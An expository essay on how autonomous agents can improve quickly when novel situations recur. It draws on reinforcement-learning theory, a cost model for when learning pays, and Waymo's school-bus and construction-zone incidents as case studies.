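# Learning from a Few Encounters When Novel Situations Recur

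## The requirement to improve quickly, and where it comes from

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions over time, such as a robot, a driverless car, or a program that works at a computer terminal. Its developers build and train it for some range of conditions, but nobody can list every condition it will meet outside the laboratory. Sooner or later it will face a novel situation, meaning one beyond that range, and some of these situations recur. A clumsy improvised response may be good enough the first time, but the agent should do better when the situation returns. Because such situations are rare, it has only a few encounters to learn from.

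Two minor road accidents illustrate the problem. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a backwards-facing pickup that was angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck were oriented differently.

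Neither car carried riders, and the collisions caused no injuries and little damage. The first car's collision did not change how the second car behaved. Waymo's engineers studied the collisions, wrote and tested a fix, and began sending it to the fleet on 20 December. Every car had it by 12 January 2024. The fleet improved after two encounters, but people did the learning, and it took them nine days to get the fix to any car.

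### Time steps, episodes and encounters

Much of the research on agents that learn for themselves uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns what to do from rewards that follow its own actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop. At each time step the agent is in some state (for a car, its position and speed and the traffic around it). It picks an action, such as braking, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards

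r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner.

An episode is one run of a task from start to end, after which the agent begins again from a fresh starting state. The usual objective scores the policy on a single episode. It does not measure how many episodes the learner used to find a good policy, which matters a great deal for an agent at work in the world. Sample efficiency refers to how little experience a learner needs to reach a given performance. A related quantity, regret, is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best one available.

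Reinforcement learning tends to need a lot of data. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a toy example in which an agent on a flat plane must find a goal hidden somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions with the environment to learn one such task. Few-shot learning means learning a task within a handful of episodes.

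The interactions in that comparison are time steps, which are far shorter than encounters. An encounter is one whole occasion on which the agent meets the situation. Suppose a car's software makes ten decisions a second and spends half a minute behind the towed pickup. That encounter contains 300 time steps, so a learner that needs 300,000 steps would have to meet the pickup a thousand times. It would also learn less from those 300 steps than from 300 encounters, because the steps all involve the same pickup, street and outcome. An encounter need not be an episode either. The two may coincide in a game, where the agent can replay the same level from the start, but a car on a public road can't start over, and the encounter is a short part of its continuous operation.

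### Eight requirements for situations outside the design

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, state the demand for quick improvement most directly. They note that an agent might meet infinitely many situations, but the money and time for training it are limited. Developers therefore make assumptions, such as that a car for the North American market will only ever drive on the right. Together these assumptions define the agent's design scope, and a situation that breaks them is out of design scope.

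Wray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of novel situation, using examples from driving. A situation is out of distribution when the agent has the right concepts for it but the particular combination of values lies outside its experience. For example, a car that learned on roads with speed limits mostly under 100 miles per hour may have to drive much faster. A situation is out of designed-feature scope when the sensors pick up the relevant data but the agent has no suitable feature to represent it. This happens when a camera-based lane-following system that was trained without snow has to follow a snowy road. A situation is out of observation when the sensors cannot register what matters. For example, a car that cannot tell lava from rock will plan its way around both the same way when it drives near an active volcano.

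The paper is not quite consistent about out-of-distribution situations. Its introduction contrasts them with out-of-design-scope situations, treating the first as a difference of quantity and the second as a difference of quality, but its table then lists out-of-distribution situations as a category of out-of-design-scope ones. The towed pickup in Phoenix was probably an out-of-distribution situation, since the cars' software accounted for trucks and their orientation but failed on an unusual combination.

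What the car can learn from repetition also depends on the kind of situation. It can learn from each fast drive using the concepts it already has. In snow, it needs a new feature before more drives will help much. As long as lava and rock look alike to its sensors, even a hundred encounters could teach it little more than to avoid anything rock-like near a volcano.

From the analyses of other researchers (they cite a review of autonomous forklifts) and from their own experience of building agents, Wray and colleagues derive eight requirements:

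1. Survive in settings where a single failure may destroy the agent or do serious harm.
2. Perform where actions and events are irreversible.
3. Scale to long, complex tasks with many objectives, some of them in conflict.
4. Work with sensors that show only part of the situation.
5. Adapt to an open world by learning new strategies and changing old ones.
6. React fast when the moment demands it, and think for longer when there is time.
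7. Persevere with the mission at the first encounter, without counting on a repeat.
8. Improve efficiently, from a few exposures, when comparable situations return.

### Coping once and improving afterwards

In their eighth requirement, Wray and colleagues argue that out-of-design-scope events may recur and that poor solutions to them can have serious consequences. "Muddling through" later, comparable situations is therefore unacceptable, and the agent must improve quickly from a few exposures. They offer no data or citation for this, and they don't specify how many exposures count as "few" or what level of performance would count as having improved. The requirement is demanding mainly because later situations need only be "comparable", so they may look different from the first. An agent that learned only how to handle one backwards pickup on one Phoenix street would not meet it.

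Requirement 7 concerns the first encounter. The agent has to respond to the situation and keep to its mission without assuming that it will see the situation again. An agent can satisfy either requirement and fail the other. For example, a delivery robot that finds a locked door on its route and works out a slow detour through the basement has persevered, but if it works out the same detour from scratch every morning, it has not improved. A robot that gives up on the first morning and goes straight to a better entrance on the third has improved, but it did not persevere in the first encounter.

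Most tests of agents under novelty measure only the first encounter. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that work at a computer terminal this way. They took tasks that a capable model had solved, identified an assumption behind the solution, and changed the environment so that the assumption no longer held. For example, if a solution depended on saving a file in a certain directory, the altered version might make that directory read-only. The instructions and grading stayed the same, and the researchers kept only altered tasks that a model could still solve. On the easiest of three benchmarks, the average success rate of seven models on a single attempt fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5, which scored highest on the unaltered tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The models that adapted worst tended to repeat approaches that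 had already failed and to stop early. These figures are relevant to requirement 7 because each one measures a single attempt, with no later encounter in which the agent could improve.

Evidence on requirement 8 comes from *LEAF* (2026), a study of general-purpose AI models that control robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models repeatedly attempted four physical tasks. After each attempt they were told only whether it had succeeded, though they could also see what happened for themselves. In one task a transparent lid was in the way, and no agent removed it in 36 attempts. In two others the failure was easy to see (a weighted card tipped off a shelf, or an empty carton buckled under a load), but the agents repeated the choice that had caused it in roughly 90% of later attempts. Fresh agents whose instructions named the hidden cause succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs, so the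 robots' movements were not the obstacle. Four tasks are a small sample, but they test about the easiest form of recurrence, in which the same situation returns immediately, and some of the strongest models of late 2026 still mostly failed to change their approach.

### What Wray and colleagues find lacking in existing approaches

Wray and colleagues compare the main existing approaches with their list of requirements and conclude that none meets them all. Some of their judgments depend on the requirement to improve.

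The simplest case is a fallback, a response that the designers fix in advance for any situation the agent does not understand, such as a drone returning to base. A fallback fails requirement 8 because it stays the same however often the situation recurs. If the fallback is to abandon the task, it fails requirement 7 as well. Its success also depends on the designers' assumptions about when it should take over, which are the kind of assumptions that an out-of-design-scope situation breaks.

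Another approach steers the agent from unfamiliar states back towards familiar ones. Wray and colleagues give the example of single-life reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to finish a task within one continuous life, with no resets. The method biases the agent towards states for which it already has estimates of future reward, in the hope that it can succeed from there. However, the agent may have no way back to those states, and trying to return may pull it off its mission. Wray and colleagues conclude that the approach "does not itself enable" efficient improvement (requirement 8), wording that leaves room for a designer to add something that does.

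Some reinforcement learning agents at first treat a novel situation as if it were familiar, act on their existing policy, and adjust gradually as results come in. Wray and colleagues object to this because it does nothing to prevent a catastrophic failure along the way, not because it takes too many encounters. They accept that gradual adaptation may be fine in training. Their first requirement rules out repeated exposure as a way to adapt wherever one failure could be fatal, which is in some tension with asking the agent to learn from exposures at all.

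Deliberation with a fallback comes closer to what Wray and colleagues want. A robot tries to work out a new plan, and if it reaches a preset limit on time or search, it reverts to a default behaviour. It may solve the problem on the spot, and if it doesn't, it may still avoid disaster. Wray and colleagues object that the limits are set without regard to how urgent the actual situation is. They add that the combination brings no improvement over time, especially when the robot ends up using the fallback. Unless the robot stores a successful plan, it has to search for it again at the next encounter, under the same time pressure.

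The paper says that deliberation by itself cannot ensure "perseverance (R8)", apparently by mistake, since perseverance is number 7 on its own list. It explicitly applies requirement 8 to only three approaches: the fallback, the return to familiar states, and deliberation with a fallback. Unsurprisingly, all three fail, since none is designed to learn quickly from repeated encounters.

Wray and colleagues never name meta-learning or episodic memory, two of the likelier candidates. Meta-learning trains a learner on many tasks so that it picks up a new one quickly, and episodic memory stores particular past experiences that the agent can look up later. They also base their verdicts on argument from how each method works, and say they present no implementation, even of their own proposal, which combines quick appraisals of a situation with reasoning about how to decide. Their finding that nothing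 yet meets the whole list is therefore a judgement about the approaches they reviewed, and whether some other method can meet requirement 8 remains an empirical question.

### Radical autonomy and open-world AI

This requirement predates the 2025 list. Langley (2019) called for agents with "radical autonomy" in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, a paper for the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Such agents could revise their own expertise when the world changes in ways their designers did not foresee. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a new region, where kelp fouls its propellers, currents drag it off course, and the chemistry of volcanic vents degrades its batteries.

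In Langley's definition of the task, an agent has expertise that works in a known range of environments, and limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have degraded its performance. It must find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. To do so, it needs parts for acting, comparing observations with expectations, diagnosing which piece of expertise is at fault, and repairing that piece. Langley rejects ordinary reinforcement learning for physical settings without a simulator because it needs millions of runs. Langley also notes that changes may occur repeatedly, and that relearning from scratch each time is undesirable. This is close to requirement 8, but Langley has in mind a world that keeps changing, whereas Wray and colleagues are concerned with the same problem recurring.

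Langley drew on plans for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams built agents and six built the tests, with a firewall between the two groups so that the agents' designers could not prepare for the novelties. The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. The novelties were of eight types, including new objects, goals and events. In chess, for example, captured pieces might re-enter the game after a delay.

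In each trial an agent worked through a series of instances, such as games, and the evaluators introduced a novelty at a point the agent did not know in advance. They divided the agent's performance after the novelty by a standard agent's performance before it, so a score of 1 meant that the agent did as well as the standard agent had. They computed this ratio over all the instances after the novelty and also over the first 10% of them. The early score rewards fast adaptation, but the number of encounters it covers depends on the length of the trial. If 20 games follow the novelty, it covers two of them, and if 1,000 follow, it covers 100. The novelty also stayed in place once introduced, so the trials did not test whether an agent could still use a lesson after a long gap.

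Holder and colleagues list few-shot adaptation among the field's future directions, which suggests they did not consider the problem solved in 2025. They define an open-world agent as one that has to recognise and adapt to novelty by itself and in real time. This excludes driverless cars as companies now run them, because developers collect data from many vehicles, retrain the software and send out a new version.

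Updating cars through developers lets engineers test a fix before any car drives with it, and one fix reaches thousands of cars. But the situation can recur before an update arrives, and it may come back in another form. A recall report that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes one such series. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes, this time by driving between the cones. Waymo began sending new software to 3,871 cars on 16 June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reported at least eight further incidents between 1 October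 and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

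## What a poor solution costs when the situation returns

Wray and colleagues argue for requirement 8 on the grounds that novel situations recur and that a poor solution does some harm each time. This doesn't establish how much effort an agent should put into learning, because the situation might return only once a century, or the poor solution might waste only ten seconds. Whether the argument holds depends on how the effort of learning compares with the harm per occurrence multiplied by the number of occurrences.

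### When learning pays

Let g be the excess cost of a poor response, meaning what the agent loses compared with the best response it could have made. Let n be the expected number of recurrences. Let L be the one-off cost of learning a better response, which includes engineers' time, computing and any damage from failed experiments. An agent that muddles through pays n × g, so learning pays when

n × g > L

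Suppose a delivery robot finds a door locked and detours through the basement, which adds 10 minutes. If searching for a better entrance takes an hour, the search is worth it when the robot can expect to find the door locked more than six more times.

This assumes that the lesson takes effect at once and works perfectly. If d recurrences go by first, and the lesson then removes only a fraction q of the excess, learning pays when

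(n − d) × q × g > L

Suppose the robot uses the basement five more times before it starts searching, and the entrance it finds saves only half of the detour. The search is now worthwhile only if the situation recurs more than 17 times.

Many learners improve a little at every encounter instead of paying once for a complete lesson. Suppose the first poor response costs g, and each encounter multiplies the excess by a factor r between 0 and 1. The total is then

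g + rg + r²g + … = g/(1 − r)

If the excess halves each time (r = 0.5), its total stays below 2g however often the situation returns. The limit rises to 100g if the excess shrinks by only 1% each time (r = 0.99).

| Factor r | Total excess over 10 encounters | Total excess over all encounters | Encounters needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0g | 2g | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5g | 10g | 7 |
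| 0.99 | 9.6g | 100g | 69 |
| 1 (no learning) | 10g | no limit | never |

For rare situations, the ten-encounter column matters most. Over ten encounters, the learner with r = 0.99 loses 9.6g, compared with 10g for an agent that learns nothing. The slow learner would eventually do far better, but ten encounters are too few for that.

### How a fleet changes the count

There is little reason for a car to learn from a situation it encounters once in ten years. A fleet of 3,000 such cars encounters that situation 300 times a year. If the cars share what they learn, the fleet incurs L once, and over ten years the lesson is worth up to 3,000g, compared with g for a single car. If every car had to learn separately, the fleet would incur L 3,000 times and gain no advantage from its size.

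Sharing also makes slow learning faster in calendar time. At r = 0.99, halving the excess takes 69 encounters, which is 690 years for one car and about 12 weeks for the fleet. But the fleet still incurs the excess at each encounter. It would accumulate most of the 100g total within a year, whereas a lone car would not last long enough to do so.

NHTSA reasoned similarly in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It had a single media report of an incident, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so it considered it highly likely that there had been others. A situation that arises once in a million miles would happen to such a fleet about twice a week, but to a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year only about once in 83 years.

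The count also rises as the fleet grows. In October 2025, NHTSA put the number of Waymo cars with the relevant software at roughly 2,000. A later recall applied to 3,791 cars with software that NHTSA lists as in use until 20 April 2026.

### Estimating whether the next odd event will be a repeat

The cost model needs a value for n, which is hard to get for situations that nobody foresaw. The Good–Turing estimate helps by using a log of past events to approximate the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

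Suppose a fleet's engineers have logged 60 odd events and sorted them into 30 kinds. Eighteen kinds occurred once, six occurred twice, and six occurred five times each (18 + 12 + 30 = 60). The estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events:

18/60 = 30%

The other 70% is the chance of a repeat. To see why this works, imagine taking one event out of the log at random. The remaining 59 include another of its kind unless it was the only one, which is true of 18 of the 60.

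A more general version of the formula estimates the chance that a given kind will return. If N is the number of events and Nₖ is the number of kinds seen exactly k times, the chance that the next event will be one of those Nₖ kinds is about (k + 1) × Nₖ₊₁/N. For the kinds seen once, this is 2 × 6/60, or 20%. Divided among 18 kinds, that is about 1.1% each, so each should return about 0.7 times over the next 60 events. For kinds with higher counts, the raw share is a reasonable guide, so a kind seen five times should return about five times. If all kinds had the same g and L, the engineers should start with the six frequent ones.

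The estimate assumes that the mix of events stays the same. A move to a new city changes that mix, and so does new software, which can suddenly make an ordinary situation troublesome.

How many events count as repeats also depends on how the engineers sort the log. Most will be repeats if every blocked lane is one kind of event, but nearly all will look new if each combination of vehicle, street and weather is a separate kind. Requirement 8 concerns "comparable" situations but doesn't specify how to group them. A grouping is useful when a single lesson covers every event in a group, but the engineers may not know which events belong together until they have found the cause.

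### Measuring how an agent recovers

The total excess in the cost model corresponds to regret against the best policy, summed over all encounters after the agent's world changes. Tests of adaptation often report other measures, and a good score on those doesn't guarantee low regret.

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, built a test on MiniGrid, a simple world of squares in which an agent picks up keys, opens doors and walks to a goal. At a chosen episode the software changes a rule. They propose four measures:

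- *Resilience* is how much better the trained agent does than a randomly acting one just after the change, before it has adapted at all.
- *One-shot adaptive performance* is how well it does after one episode in the changed world.
- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of interactions it needs before its performance settles.
- *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is the level at which it settles, again compared with a random agent.

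An agent trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, practised for 500,000 time steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, on a six-by-six grid with one door and two keys. Then the door stopped accepting the first key and began accepting the second. A random agent scores zero on this task. The trained agent's resilience was 0.05, and after one episode it scored 0.22. It took about 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of around 0.8, which was lower than before the change. If episodes kept their earlier average length, that is about 1,200 encounters with the changed door.

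Each of the four measures describes one feature of the learning curve, while regret is the area above the curve. Two agents might both score 0.2 after the first episode and settle at 0.8 after 1,200 episodes. The first stays at 0.2 for ten episodes, jumps to 0.75, and climbs steadily to 0.8. The second stays at 0.2 until the end. Compared with an agent that scores 0.8 from the start, the first loses about 36 units of reward and the second about 720, although all four measures could be identical for both.

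Resilience can also be misleading when a change makes a better route available. Balloch and colleagues distinguish changes that lengthen the best route from changes that open a shortcut, such as a door that no longer needs a key. An agent that keeps fetching the key performs as well as it did before, so it appears unaffected, but it now takes unnecessary steps in every episode. This is the least visible form of muddling through, since no failure prompts the agent to look for a better solution.

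### When muddling through is reasonable

Muddling through is often the right choice in the cost model, although Requirement 8 calls it "unacceptable" without qualification. A car that meets a film crew's fake roadblock may never meet another, so n is close to zero. If the basement detour adds only 20 seconds to the robot's trip, g is too small to matter. And sometimes L is very large. A car whose sensors cannot tell lava from rock needs new hardware, and a robot that could only learn by experimenting near people might do more damage while learning than it would ever prevent afterward.

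L should also include the risk that learning from one situation makes the agent worse at handling others. For example, an agent that changes its policy after one unusual morning may do worse on ordinary mornings.

Wray and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds when n × g is large, which can happen because the situation is common across a fleet or because a single failure could kill somebody. In the second case an average is a poor guide, since we would expect a long run of harmless outcomes before the first disaster.

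The political scientist Charles Lindblom used the phrase more favourably in a 1959 essay, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", to defend the way government officials actually work. He argued that nobody has the knowledge or time to list every goal and every option and choose the best, as theory prescribes. Officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, look at the result, and adjust. They learn as they go, so r is somewhat below 1, while the agents that Wray and colleagues have in mind repeat the same improvisation, so r equals 1. Lindblom's method also relies on mistakes being small enough to correct at the next step, and under requirements 1 and 2 an agent in the open world can't count on that.

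### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

A long series of incidents with Waymo's driverless cars illustrates these quantities. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a swing-out stop sign, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the road past the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

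The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. From the first day of school, 19 August, to 14 November, the cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one case, the car passed while a student was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

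Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the whole fleet received it between 5 and 17 November. The rollout finished eight weeks after the first event Waymo knows of, on 22 September.

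On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was the formal record of the November update, which every car already had, though many accounts treat the recall as a second repair.

The district complained that five more violations had occurred after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. All five happened before the rollout ended on 17 November, so the cars involved may not yet have had the fix. A missing update is less likely to explain the next violation, on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

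In early December the district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and district staff spent four hours doing whatever its engineers asked. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January. By early March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

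### Several causes behind the same violation

The fault that Waymo repaired probably accounts for only some of these incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven remain unexplained. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by January 2026, counting from May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

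The videos support this. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, compared them with Waymo's explanation, that the car slows or stops for the bus and then sets off too early. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the incidents the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. The district's transport director also said that some cars did not stop.

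One of the later violations had yet another cause, a wrong answer from a human. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Nobody was hurt.

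In this case the software handled uncertainty roughly as it should, by stopping and asking a person, but the person gave the wrong answer. No change to the feature that keeps cars out of a bus's way could have prevented this. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

As in the Good–Turing estimate, whether an event counts as new depends on how events are sorted. The January violation was the latest of more than 20 in Austin, but it may have been the first with its particular cause. Parents and regulators reasonably count outcomes, but a fix works on causes. When several causes produce the same violation, completely repairing one of them leaves q, the fraction of the excess that the lesson removes, well below 1.

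### The rate of violations before and after the update

The update appears to have helped in Austin. The cameras caught 19 violations in the roughly 12 weeks up to 14 November, and the district issued six more tickets in the 16 weeks after the rollout. The weekly rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, or closer to a third after allowing for school holidays, which would put q at around 0.7. The numbers are small, and nobody has published how many school buses the cars met in each period.

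On 6 November 2026, a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", a majority of them after 17 November 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA is still seeking answers and has not found that the fix failed.

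Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate could still have fallen, because the faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the repair was complete, while the period afterwards was much longer and the fleet was growing. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. Still, the majority after the fix shows that the update left a substantial part of the problem in place.

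Waymo has consistently said that its cars do better than people. When announcing the recall, it said it believed the update had made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision, as Education Week reported. In November 2026 the company told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. How much that record proves depends on how many stopped buses the cars met, and the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

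Koopman disputes the comparison with people. About 200 Waymo cars in the Austin area had collected 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, while Koopman estimates that only about 1% of human drivers there had a problem of this kind. But a robotaxi may drive for most of the day and pass many more buses than a family car does, and Koopman does not adjust for that. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus, but Waymo has not published the data needed to do this.

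Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, also told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas ticketed people tended not to reoffend. Koopman quotes Pickford's figure that about 98% of those who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. This is not strong evidence of learning, because if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, around 99% of ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first. The fall in yearly violations is better evidence. According to the district's transport director, drivers passed stopped buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year before the cameras arrived, and a little over 7,000 times a year since.

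### Who pays while the fix is on its way

The school district did not want to wait for the engineers, so on 20 November it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. A few days later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service.

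Koopman argues that Waymo should have agreed. Developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is supposed to drive safely. Koopman writes that once the incidents showed the cars could not handle stopped school buses, Waymo should have excluded such buses from that domain until it had a proven fix. The cars could have avoided school hours, known bus routes or scheduled stops, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading.

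In the cost model, avoidance brings the number of recurrences before the lesson takes effect, d, close to zero. Avoidance loses some rides, but it allows time to learn without exposing anyone to the fault. Without avoidance, d was very large. If the cars met thousands of school buses a week in the autumn of 2025, as Peña said they did in January, they met well over ten thousand between the first known event and the end of the rollout. Most of those encounters presumably went well, but each carried some chance of the fault.

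The two sides disagreed partly because they stood to lose different things. Waymo bears L, along with the lost revenue if it suspends service. Its direct share of g was a $300 fine, and 25 of those come to $7,500, which is trivial next to the cost of changing and validating the software. Almost all of the rest of g was the risk of hitting a child, which fell on the children. A company that counted only its own expenses might conclude that muddling through was the better choice. The formula n × g > L gives a sensible answer only if g includes everyone's losses.

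### Engineers' updates and an agent's own learning

As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, the learning took place in the company, not in the cars. Somebody had to notice the violations, find a cause, write a fix, test it and send it out. The last step worked well, and the fix reached more than 3,000 cars in 12 days. The weak step seems to have been finding the causes, since the company repaired one and others remained.

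The fault arrived through the same channel. According to Waymo, the cars already had the feature for staying out of a bus's way, and it caused no trouble with school buses until the August release changed the predictions it used. Because the whole fleet shares each update, a mistake in one affects every car, and its consequences recur as often as any car in the fleet meets the situation. Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses, so this was not an out-of-design-scope situation in Wray and colleagues' sense. The case is good evidence about the consequences of recurrence and how a fleet gets repaired, but weaker evidence about how an agent copes with something it was never built for.

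It also gives no evidence that a car learning by itself would have done better. Such a car would have needed to know that it had done something wrong, but it would have passed the bus, hit nobody and arrived sooner. If it were rewarded for making progress and avoiding collisions, as it might be in a simple design, every violation would have been rewarded, and repetition would have strengthened the habit. The correction came weeks later, as a ticket mailed to the registered owner. The immediate feedback on 12 January was worse than none, because a car that stored the remote agent's answer as a lesson would have learned that it need not wait for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms.

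## How few encounters can be enough

An agent may have too much to learn from a few encounters, even if it gets accurate feedback after each one. How much it has to learn depends on what it already knows, and learning theory gives some idea of how much difference that knowledge makes.

### Starting from nothing

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved limits on how fast any algorithm can learn a finite problem by trial and error. The problem has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent plays T episodes. For any algorithm there is a problem of this size on which its expected regret is at least

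√(H³SAT) / (48√6)

provided that T is at least H × S × A. The same bound also appears as √(H²SAT), without the constant, in works such as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), where T counts steps instead of episodes.

Suppose H = 12, S = 10 and A = 2. The formula gives at least 24 units of lost reward after 240 episodes and 49 after 960. Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the total loss, so the average loss per episode halves. These figures are low compared with the reward available, which is up to 2,880 units over 240 episodes, but they are guaranteed minimums calculated with a cautious constant. The formula is more useful for showing how difficulty grows with the size of the problem.

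A handful of encounters is far fewer than the 240 episodes at which the formula starts to apply. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, quote the bound, again without its constant, as the smaller of √(H³SAT) and HT. HT is the maximum total reward over T episodes. When T is below H × S × A, HT is the smaller term, so the loss can be proportional to that maximum.

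The problems in the proof show why. With the numbers above, the agent leaves a starting point at one of four moments, takes a path to one of four end points, and chooses one of two actions there, which makes 32 combinations. All but one give a 50% chance of reaching a state with a reward of 1 at each of the last five steps, and the other gives a 70% chance. The agent learns nothing about the other combinations by trying one, so five encounters can cover at most five of the 32. Even for those five, a single success or failure hardly distinguishes 50% from 70%.

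Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also bound the number of episodes an algorithm needs if it must find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, whatever the problem. In the worst case the average is at least

H³SA / (3456ε²) × ln(1/δ)

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 120 episodes, for a problem with ten states and two actions.

### Choosing among known candidates

Now suppose the delivery robot knows that the building follows one of 16 locking schedules and has a copy of each. Suppose also that it can always find an hour at which half of the remaining schedules have the door locked. Each visit then halves the list, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so four visits identify the schedule. A list of 1,000 schedules would need only ten visits. The number of visits doesn't depend on the size of the building.

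But the visits have to be informative. If each visit ruled out only one schedule, the robot might need 15 visits. A robot that arrives at 9 a.m. every day learns nothing after the first morning, so it may be worth making one delivery at an unusual hour just to see whether the door is open.

Evidence is also rarely this clean. Suppose two schedules remain, and staff do not follow either exactly. Under schedule A the door is open at noon on 90% of days, and under schedule B on 10%. Finding it open at noon multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and finding it locked divides them by 9. If the robot starts from even odds and finds the door open at noon on two days, A becomes 81 times as likely as B.

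If the rates are 55% and 45% instead, an open door multiplies the odds by only 1.22. To be 95% confident of A, the robot must find the door open 15 more times than it finds it locked. Open and locked days are almost equally common, so a lead that large takes a long time to build.

| Chance of an open door under A and B | Factor per visit | Lead needed for 95% confidence | Average number of visits |
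|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.33 | 4 | 9.3 |
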